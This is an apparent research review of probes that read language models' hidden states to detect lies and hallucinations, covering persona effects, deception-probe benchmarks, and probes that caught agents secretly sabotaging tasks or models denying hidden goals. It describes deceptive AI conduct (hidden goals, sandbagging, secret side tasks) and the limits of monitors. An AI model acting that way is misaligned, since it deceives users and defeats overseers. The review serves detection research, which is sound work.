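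Their own probe did best. They trained it on factual statements, negated statements and questions with instructions to answer wrongly, which is much like the remedy that *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends. Its perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because they had designed its training data to remove those confounders. The persona results are more informative, because its training data contained no personas. Its average AUROC on personas stayed above 0.9 for all three models. It did worst on fictional characters, which for Llama were a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, with AUROCs of about 0.9.

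### A scholar in 1500

These tests check whether a probe can still identify the truth when a model adopts a persona, but they don't establish whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41–89% of that period's falsehoods true, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction.

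Erasing the truth directions removed only 0–13% of the persona's effect, but it should have removed most of it if the persona worked by changing what the model represents as true. A probe at the position of the generated answer correlated with that answer at 0.82–0.94, yet its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The probe's reading and the answer evidently correlate because the persona changes both, by largely separate routes.

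Ghosh is confident about the shift but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Erasing a few directions also can't rule out that the model represents the same information elsewhere in a form these probes miss. Still, the result is a warning about lie detection, because the output of a detector based on a truth direction can closely match a model's answers even if that direction plays no part in producing them.

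In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) seem to disagree with Ghosh about the size of the shift. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared falsehoods the figure would have believed with falsehoods on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both claims are false, any difference between their scores must come from something other than present-day truth, such as the persona's beliefs.

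Prompts, worked examples and ordinary fine-tuning changed the models' answers but changed the truth probe's scores only slightly. Falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted scored higher than other falsehoods, but well below true statements. A model fine-tuned to play Darwin largely withdrew its claim about the aether when a user replied that many experts disagreed.

The two studies' findings may be more similar than they look. Both found that the probe moves towards the persona, and Ghosh's figure of 41–89% describes what the models said, not how far the probe moved. The studies also used different statements and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text and applied it to chats, which on Llama 3.3 70B worked only in the deeper layers. That could explain why the plain-text probe in von Klinski's comparison, which read layer 18 of 80 in the same model, did so much worse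 than the chat version.

Some kinds of training did change the probe's scores a lot. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as reckless financial advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. In models trained this way, the scores of false claims that excused historical atrocities moved substantially towards those of true statements, and the models maintained their misaligned claims about half the time when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a change in what the model treats as true rather than a role it is playing, but they acknowledge that the probe may instead track how plausible or coherent a statement is.

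### Truth directions that flip during a conversation

A model can take on a role without anyone assigning it one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes at Google DeepMind on yes/no questions with known answers. They then replayed long conversations to Gemma 3 27B and checked the probes after each exchange, using a margin:

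margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(incorrect answer)],

where the sum runs over the questions. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the probe now favours the incorrect answers.

In their first test, they told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin for basic science questions became negative. The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data and tested it on other conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it begins by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

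The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is more likely to be playing a role than changing its mind. When they replayed an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's readings flipped as the speaker changed. Conversations written by another model had much the same effect as Gemma's own. Science-fiction stories on related themes had far less effect, presumably because a story doesn't cast the model as a character. The flips were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so this problem may grow as models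 improve.

CCS also had this problem. It usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation and was unreliable even on general questions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the success of von Klinski and colleagues' probe. Both teams included instructions to answer wrongly in their training data and tested Gemma 3 27B, yet the persona had little effect on that probe, while the output of Lampinen and colleagues' probe changed with the conversation. The obvious difference is that von Klinski and colleagues used a single question after a one-line prompt, which they list as a limitation, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used several exchanges in which the model had apparently already committed itself. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakra conversation would show whether the training data or the length of the conversation matters more.

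Other studies found similar shifts in probe readings. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that when a user and Qwen2.5-7B discuss a question, a fixed truth probe's reading moves with the answer the model keeps. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied truth and morality probes to eight models playing a liberal or a conservative. All but one of the significant differences between the two personas' readings on controversial statements were in the expected direction.

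### Whose belief a probe reads

Researchers disagree about which of these results count as failures. If a lie is a statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief, a probe that classifies the flat-earther's claims as true has failed. Cooney and colleagues instead define a lie by what the model believes in the context where it speaks. They note that a role-playing prompt might make a model sincerely adopt a false belief. On their definition, a probe whose output changes with the persona might be correctly detecting the model's current belief.

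The tests also don't separate all the things a probe might be reading. Here is how four ideal probes would judge two false statements, one from a persona and one from an assistant that is honestly mistaken:

| What the probe reads | A Ptolemaic astronomer persona says the Sun orbits the Earth | The assistant gives a wrong date that it believes |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | False | False |
| The default assistant's belief | False | True |
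| The current persona's belief | True | True |
| The answer the prompt calls for | True | False |

Persona tests use questions on which the model's default belief is true. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, because they wanted to test whether probes recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. In the remaining questions the default belief always matches the facts, so a probe could score highly by detecting either one. Questions on which the default belief is false would separate the two. They would also test the condition that Levinstein and Herrmann took from Jacqueline Harding, that a state representing the model's belief must be able to be wrong. Researchers could find such questions by collecting errors that the assistant repeats consistently when it has no reason to lie.

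A model's default beliefs can also change. If fine-tuning changes what the ordinary assistant says and defends, as it did in the models with emergent misalignment, the new falsehoods become its default beliefs. A perfect lie detector would not flag these falsehoods, even though a safety researcher would badly want to know about the change.

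## Hallucination detectors and deception detectors

A model that says something false may be lying, but it may also be mistaken or guessing. Researchers train separate probes to catch errors and lies, and the two need different labels. An error label compares the model's answer with the world. A lie label compares it with what the model itself represents as true. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

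| The model's answer | What it represents as true | Hallucination detector | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Pass | Pass |
| Sydney | Sydney | Flag | Pass |
| Sydney | Canberra | Flag | Flag |
| Canberra | Sydney | Pass | Flag |

In the bottom row, the model tries to mislead the user but has the facts wrong. Strictly speaking, a lie like the one in the third row isn't a hallucination, because the model internally represents its answer as false. But researchers usually label errors by checking answers against a reference, which doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

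A truth probe could fail as a hallucination detector or as a deception detector, depending on what it tracks. If it tracks what the model represents as true, it will miss honest mistakes, which a hallucination detector is meant to catch. If it tracks the facts, it will flag honest mistakes as lies and miss attempts to mislead in which the model says something it represents as false but which is actually true. The usual test sets rarely expose these failures, because studies of lying mostly use questions the model can answer, and studies of hallucination mostly use models with no reason to lie.

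The table leaves out guesses. A model that makes up a birthplace for an obscure person may not represent the answer as either true or false. Probes detect errors of this kind best.

### Errors at the answer token

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. The probes' accuracy was fairly high at the end of the question, fell as the model wrote, and peaked at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier studies had mostly probed the last token.

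These are the AUROCs for two of the models:

| Detector | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: common sense | Mistral: maths | Llama: trivia | Llama: common sense | Llama: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
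| Lowest output score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The bottom row uses only the scores the model gave to the words it produced, not its hidden states. This baseline matters most for transfer. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets, the probes rarely beat the output scores. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it seemed, because the researchers had counted a reversed ranking as a success. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

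They also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise the pattern of answers. The probes identified questions that had produced more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84–0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59–0.67 for questions where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Hidden states seem to show a model's uncertainty much more clearly than its repeated mistakes.

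### Probing for uncertainty

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, made uncertainty the label. They measured it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Compute H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If a model answers a question ten times and says "Paris" every time, the entropy of its answers is 0. If it says "Naples" five times, "Rome" three times and "Berlin" twice, the entropy is 1.03. Kossen and colleagues divided questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and once it is trained, using it doesn't require sampling ten answers.

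On familiar datasets, these probes detected errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. On a dataset left out of training, they did better by an average of 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. In support, they report that probes had higher AUROCs for predicting entropy than for predicting correctness. To test whether the probe tracked uncertainty or a spurious feature, they gave one model a passage that contained the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe's estimate of uncertainty fell, although the probe had not been trained on such passages. They did find one likely spurious feature in a medical dataset. It contained many yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy, so a probe could do well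 there just by recognising them.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss a mistake that the model makes consistently, because if the model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its answers have zero entropy.

*PARALLAX* (2026) reports much worse results for the method. It compares 22 detectors on 12 models. On answers that the models generated themselves, every detector trained without labels was close to chance, including semantic entropy probes. Supervised probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.91. *PARALLAX* also tests a classifier that sees only the text, and argues that a probe which does no better is merely detecting phrasing. Such a probe provides no evidence that the hidden states add information beyond the text, but it could reach the same score without detecting phrasing.

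### Invented names in long answers

Most of these studies used short answers, but a long medical or legal answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes, so that the probes can flag invented names, dates and citations immediately.

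For labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or date and mark it as supported or not. In a phrase like "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, so labelling every token as false would mislead the probe. They therefore trained it partly on the highest score within each phrase:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × Σ cross-entropy(label of phrase, highest p in phrase),

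where ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. An invented phrase then needs only one token with a high score, while every token in a supported phrase must score low.

The table shows AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. The method in the last column adds small trainable changes to the model's own layers, so it isn't a probe in the usual sense.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with changes to the model |
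|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The maths result is the most surprising, because the training data contained only factual questions. The probes transferred less well from short to long answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

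The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 phrases. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of them but flagged 16% of the unchanged phrases. The method isn't designed to catch a false claim that links two real people or places, since neither name is invented.

Obeso and colleagues also had each model read text written by the other models. AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on a model's own text, so the detector doesn't depend much on what the writer knew. *Grounding Probes* (2026) takes the same approach, using only the hidden states of a separate observer model. It doesn't compare them with the writer's own hidden states, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an observer. The approach makes sense for error labels, because a citation is invented no matter who wrote it, but whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker.

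### Recall and truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that error probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something, whether or not it is true. A model may correctly say that Barack Obama studied in Chicago and wrongly say that he was born there, because the same strong association produces both answers. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston, it is probably guessing.

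To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. On 12,293 questions built from Wikidata, Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers:

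| Detector | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

These probes were trained on associated hallucinations, so their low scores don't show a failure to transfer. Some of the resemblance to correct answers comes from the sorting, which selected errors that depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do. The last-token probe also used only the final layer, and Orgad and colleagues had found that middle and later layers work best. An AUROC of 0.69 is still well above chance, so the hidden states probably hold some information about truth beyond recall.

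Because unassociated hallucinations made up 84% of Llama's errors, a detector could have a good average score while missing many associated hallucinations. Associated hallucinations were also more common on popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 1% for the least-viewed. Fine-tuning also worked less well on them. A Llama model trained to refuse when it would otherwise guess refused on 82% of new examples, compared with 33% for one trained to refuse associated hallucinations.

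Of these errors, associated hallucinations are the most like the honest mistake about Sydney. A probe that detected the model's beliefs perfectly might flag none of them. That would make it a poor hallucination detector but would not count against it as a lie detector.

### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

A deception detector needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist, and that the proposed workarounds help but aren't enough.

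*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced what Cooney and colleagues call the Apollo probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes its training. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented the same factual statement as the model's own response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They dropped the last five tokens, leaving for example "The blue whale is the", so the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement was true. As a shortcut, they labeled each example by its instruction rather than by whether the model had made an error or lied.

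The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). But it raised false alarms on honest answers, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company's reputation. Asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may react to a truthful answer where the role calls for a lie.

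To see what determines a probe's performance, they trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of instructions, factual datasets, tokens and layers. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the dataset 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The figures don't establish this conclusion, because the instruction also served as the label, and changing what a probe has to predict should affect its performance more than changing the examples. Shares of variance also depend on how widely each factor varies, and they tested only three layers of Gemma.

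Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and telling a partial truth, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The original instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen on a few separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is too optimistic because they used the test results to choose the probe. When they chose on half of a dataset and tested on the other half, the chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

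### Liars' Bench and a reversed probe

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and others, collects honest and dishonest answers that open-weight models produced. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the world or the model itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (2026) that existing detectors consistently failed on some kinds of lies, especially those that the transcript alone doesn't reveal.

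Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven types of probe on four of its datasets. They trained the main probes on other examples of lying, and trained an "upper-bound" probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. These are the AUROCs for Mistral Small 24B:

| Lie | Logistic probe, 20% of the way through the layers | Logistic probe, 66% | Upper bound, 66% |
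|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be something it isn't, such as a human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar score, 0.12, in the original benchmark. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie and direct fabrication in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the probe was detecting something else, such as caution. A model sounds cautious when it falsely denies having dangerous knowledge, but the lies in the training data may not sound cautious.

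The upper-bound scores suggest that the missing information was in the hidden states, but they don't show that it was information about lying. A denial usually looks different from an honest answer, so a classifier given only the text might also do well, and the study didn't include one as a baseline.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports that a probe trained on deceptive role-play had an AUROC of 0.71 on an insider-trading dataset and 0.61 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to about a dozen of the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. They chose the directions using labels from the new task but still fitted the weights on role-play, and the AUROCs rose to 0.93 and 0.83. So the role-play data contained directions that transferred, but ordinary training had put too much weight on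 others. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions, without labels from the new tasks, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.66.

### FIBS and sabotage by agents

The largest attempt at a general detector so far is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). To avoid some of the problems raised by Smith and colleagues, it targets knowing falsehoods rather than intent. A knowing falsehood is a statement the model believes to be false, even if the statement is true.

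Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may clearly establish the fact, the model may state it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or training may have required the model to learn it. They call a lie contextual if the conversation establishes the fact and introspective otherwise. Contextual lies are much easier to label in bulk, so their dataset, FIBS, consists of 163,016 conversations labelled this way.

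About three-quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?"

| Earlier answer | Reply | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Lie |
| Deceptive | Yes | Lie |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that detects only the word "yes", or only the earlier lie, will be right half the time. The contrast between honest and deceptive instructions did not guard against such shortcuts in this way.

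The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once, and tested them on AI agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to secretly complete a harmful or unauthorised side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

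On two collections of such tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, while the best monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was greater at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms. On Qwen3.5-397B, one of the probes then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that followed the start of sabotage than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large model, and was far cheaper to run.

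The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, while the hidden states could carry traces of it. But a probe that detected only the secret instructions would also have flagged the steps before the sabotage began, and those flags counted as false alarms. The agents were also told to sabotage, so the result may not carry over to a model that does so without instructions.

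### Lies that leave no trace in the text

The best evidence that the FIBS probes detect something about the speaker comes from two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no monitor that saw only the text could tell the lie from the honest denial. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

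Across eight models trained to hide a goal, the same type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own linear probes had a median of 0.75 on a larger set. A much simpler method did equally well, with a median of 0.913. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two replies. They kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged, so the test is weak evidence about lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

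In one case, the model recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied having a goal of promoting it. The probe caught 94% of those denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the same model talked to a customer on the free plan, it behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials. The free-plan persona may not represent itself as having the goal, in which case it wasn't lying. An auditor who tested only that persona would still have missed the hidden goal.

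Another test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A Claude model labeled each answer by judging whether it was false, so the label is an error label. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat these answers as lies because the models probably learned the facts in training. That is plausible for a model that sometimes gives the true answer, but the label would also cover a falsehood the model believed.

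### False alarms and baselines

The two lines of work differ in more than their labels:

| | Hallucination detectors | Deception detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Reference answers or web search | Instructions, the conversation or separate evidence of belief |
| Main baselines | Output probabilities and repeated sampling | Text monitors and asking the model |
| Result of a false alarm | The system withholds or checks a correct answer | Someone investigates or blocks an honest model |
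| Where transfer fails | New skills, longer answers, strong associations | New motives, role-play, refusals |

Errors are common, so a hallucination detector can be useful despite many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names in a set of answers are invented. Obeso and colleagues' best detector for Llama-3.3-70B catches 72% of invented names when it flags 10% of real ones, so it would flag 72 invented names and 90 real ones. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a web search, but less so if it makes the model stop answering. Obeso and colleagues estimate that using the detector to cut hallucinations meaningfully would lose about half of the correct answers.

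Sabotage should be much rarer. If 10 of 100,000 steps are sabotage, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 1,000 innocent steps, so even if it catches all ten, only about one alarm in a hundred will be correct. Detectors with almost the same AUROC can catch very different shares of the sabotage at the low false-alarm rates needed here. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds on the test data, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

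### One detector or several

The evidence for using a separate detector for each kind of lie comes mainly from small linear probes. Natarajan and colleagues gained more from matching probes to datasets than from finding a better general probe. They also tested artificial examples whose kind of deception they knew in advance, and the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds. Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern for hallucinations, where probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills.

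FIBS is the main evidence on the other side. Its probes were trained on 28 families of conversations, still worked on long agent tasks unlike most of those conversations, and kept improving as the dataset grew. Moustafa and colleagues sampled only 1,000 examples for their mixture, so its failure may be due more to the small amount of data than to mixing. Making the probe more complex mattered less. On most of the larger models, linear probes scored within 0.05 of the other types on SHADE-Arena, although on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 and the two best types scored 0.98. Goyal and colleagues found that making a detector larger helped it with unfamiliar kinds of lie, but giving it access to more layers didn't always help.

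Using separate detectors also produces more false alarms. Sixteen independent probes that each flag 1% of honest answers would together flag about 15%. The total would be lower for real probes because they overlap, and six of Natarajan and colleagues' 16 gave very similar scores. But a developer who can't tell in advance which lies to expect would have to run them all. Matched probes make most sense for a few specific threats, such as a model that hides its abilities during a safety test.

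## Which latent-knowledge papers cited the probing literature

Critics of probing had been publishing for years before safety researchers trained their first truth probes. The safety researchers' reference lists give some evidence of whether they knew that work. The count below covers citations of six probing works: Alain and Bengio on linear probes, Hewitt and Liang on control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Voita and Titov on description length, Elazar and colleagues on amnesic probing, and Belinkov's review of the field.

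This section covers six papers from AI safety research. One of them, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), looked for directions in hidden states that correspond to concepts such as honesty or bias, then shifted the states along those directions to change a model's behaviour.

### Six reference lists

| Paper | Version | Which of the six it cites | Cites the ELK report? |
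|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Lists nothing later than 2022 | None | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | October 2023 | Elazar and colleagues, Belinkov | No |
| Farquhar and colleagues | December 2023 | Alain and Bengio | Yes |
| Marks and Tegmark | 2024 | Alain and Bengio | Yes |
| Cooney and colleagues | June 2026 | None | No |
| Yoo and Skapars | 2026 | Alain and Bengio, Hewitt and Liang | No |

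The count for Zou and colleagues covers only authors with surnames from A to G. None of the other five reference lists includes the works on information theory and description length.

Three papers cite Alain and Bengio, mostly as the source of the probing method. But Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers, so citing them is weak evidence of a connection to linguistics. Only two of the six papers cite any of the other works.

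The last column is for comparison. Half of the papers don't cite the ELK report either, although it gave this line of research its name. Cooney and colleagues don't cite contrast-consistent search (CCS), and all but three entries in their reference list date from 2023 or later. Some citations may therefore be missing just because researchers in this field quickly stop citing older work. That explanation fits Burns and colleagues much less well, because the control-task paper was only three years old in 2022.

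Six well-known papers aren't a random sample, and counting cited titles can understate their connection to the probing literature. Marks and Tegmark don't cite Belinkov's review, but they do cite four other papers that Belinkov co-wrote. They also cite *LEACE*, whose authors include Shauli Ravfogel and Ryan Cotterell, who both worked on probing. Counting cited authors instead could overstate the connection. Burns and colleagues cite a survey of large models with more than a hundred authors, including Hewitt and Liang, but citing that survey doesn't amount to engaging with control tasks. Citations also differ between versions of a paper. The March 2025 version of *Representation Engineering*, for example, also cites Alain and Bengio.

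### Citing a critic and running a control

Yoo and Skapars describe scepticism about methods as central to the probing literature and summarise Hewitt and Liang's argument that high accuracy isn't enough, but they don't run a control task. This is defensible, because they wanted to know why deception probes fail on new kinds of data, and a test with random labels can't explain that. They ran a control suited to their own question. Their best probes used a small set of directions chosen with the help of labels from the new task. They compared these with probes that used the same number of directions, chosen only for how much the data varied along them. The comparison probes did about as well on the easiest of three test sets and much worse on the other two.

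Other papers used controls without citing the critics. Farquhar and colleagues used probes with random weights as a lower baseline and credited the idea to Fabien Roger's post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Their "Banana" and "Shed" experiment also resembles the one in which Ravichander and colleagues added a random "c" to strings. Farquhar and colleagues don't cite that earlier experiment, which had a different purpose but would have been useful to anyone designing theirs.

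Marks and Tegmark were more careful about controls than their single citation suggests. They tested whether their probes had only learned which text was probable, and whether changing the model's hidden states changed its answers. They credit the use of negated statements to Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), not to Kassner and Schütze, who had inserted "not" into factual sentences in 2019. The idea may have reached Marks and Tegmark indirectly, or Levinstein and Herrmann may have come up with it independently.

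Zou and colleagues cite amnesic probing and ran a similar control. They found a direction that separated famous quotations from invented ones and subtracted it from a model's hidden states while it completed famous quotations. The share of quotations the model reproduced exactly fell from 89.3% to 47.6%. When they randomly shuffled the numbers in the direction before subtracting it, the share was 85.4%, so a change of that size did little damage by itself. Elazar and colleagues had removed random directions in their amnesic probing experiments for the same reason.

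The number of citations is some evidence of which literature researchers were reading when they decided what to test, but it is a poor measure of how carefully they tested their probes.

### Prompting as the nearest neighbour

Dan Klein, a co-author of the CCS paper, has long worked in natural language processing, the field in which linguists developed probing, so someone on the team had very likely heard of the debate. The reference list suggests an explanation other than unfamiliarity, since it includes two earlier papers by Klein, both about getting models to answer questions from prompts.

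The usual way to get answers without labels was to prompt the model, so Burns and colleagues treated prompting as the main alternative to CCS. Their related-work section covers prompting and truthfulness but not probing. A control task would also have been awkward to run, because CCS has no training labels to randomise.

They did heed warnings from the prompting literature. Their calibration method, adapted from one of the two Klein papers, raised the average accuracy of prompting from 62.8% to 67.2%. This reduced their headline result, the lead of CCS over prompting, from 8.4 points to 4. When a prefix of correct answers affected their models much as a prefix of absurd ones did, they noted that earlier work on prompts had found something similar.

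This explains the CCS paper fairly well, but not the papers that trained probes on labels. Marks and Tegmark trained probes this way, as did Cooney and colleagues in 2026, after many people had complained about missing citations.

A difference in aims may explain more of the later cases. Cooney and colleagues wanted to know what would justify a confident claim about a model's beliefs. They took their method from safety engineering, which breaks an argument into claims, evidence and assumptions to expose its gaps. They also rechecked the Apollo probe, whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, which no control task would have exposed, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2%.

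Different aims only partly excuse a latent-knowledge paper for not citing the probing literature, because researchers who want to know what a model believes still have to know what they can conclude from a probe's score.

### Separate venues

Saphra and Wiegreffe put more weight on where people published. In their history, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work until mid-2023 on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. The newcomers may have taken the linguists' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, but many linguists didn't know the community existed.

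The reference list of Farquhar and colleagues fits this account, since several of the earlier criticisms of CCS they discuss are forum posts, including the one from which they took the random-probe baseline. A linguist who read only conference papers would have missed those criticisms.

But the separation was never complete. In 2023, Burns and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, where Adi and colleagues had presented their early probing study in 2017. Cheang and colleagues list Azaria and Mitchell's paper on lying as a 2023 publication of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the linguists' society. Separate venues can explain why people didn't come across each other's work by chance, but not why someone training a linear probe wouldn't search for earlier work on linear probes.

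The habit also predates AI safety research on language models. Saphra counted citations in the proceedings of a large machine-learning conference in 2020 and found that over three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Machine-learning researchers treated language as an application, and safety researchers who came from machine learning may have inherited that view.

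### Belinkov on both sides

Belinkov, who wrote the standard review of probing, later co-wrote *Inside-Out* and the study of error detectors by Orgad and colleagues. *Inside-Out* omitted the usual controls.

*Inside-Out* omits these controls, although its co-author Belinkov certainly knew them. The team may have judged that other precautions mattered more for their question. So when a paper by safety researchers omits the controls, that is only weak evidence that the researchers hadn't heard of them.

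### What researchers said about the divide

The complaints became public in 2023. Belinkov welcomed *Representation Engineering* on social media as important work, but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Ravfogel and others said that particular results weren't new.

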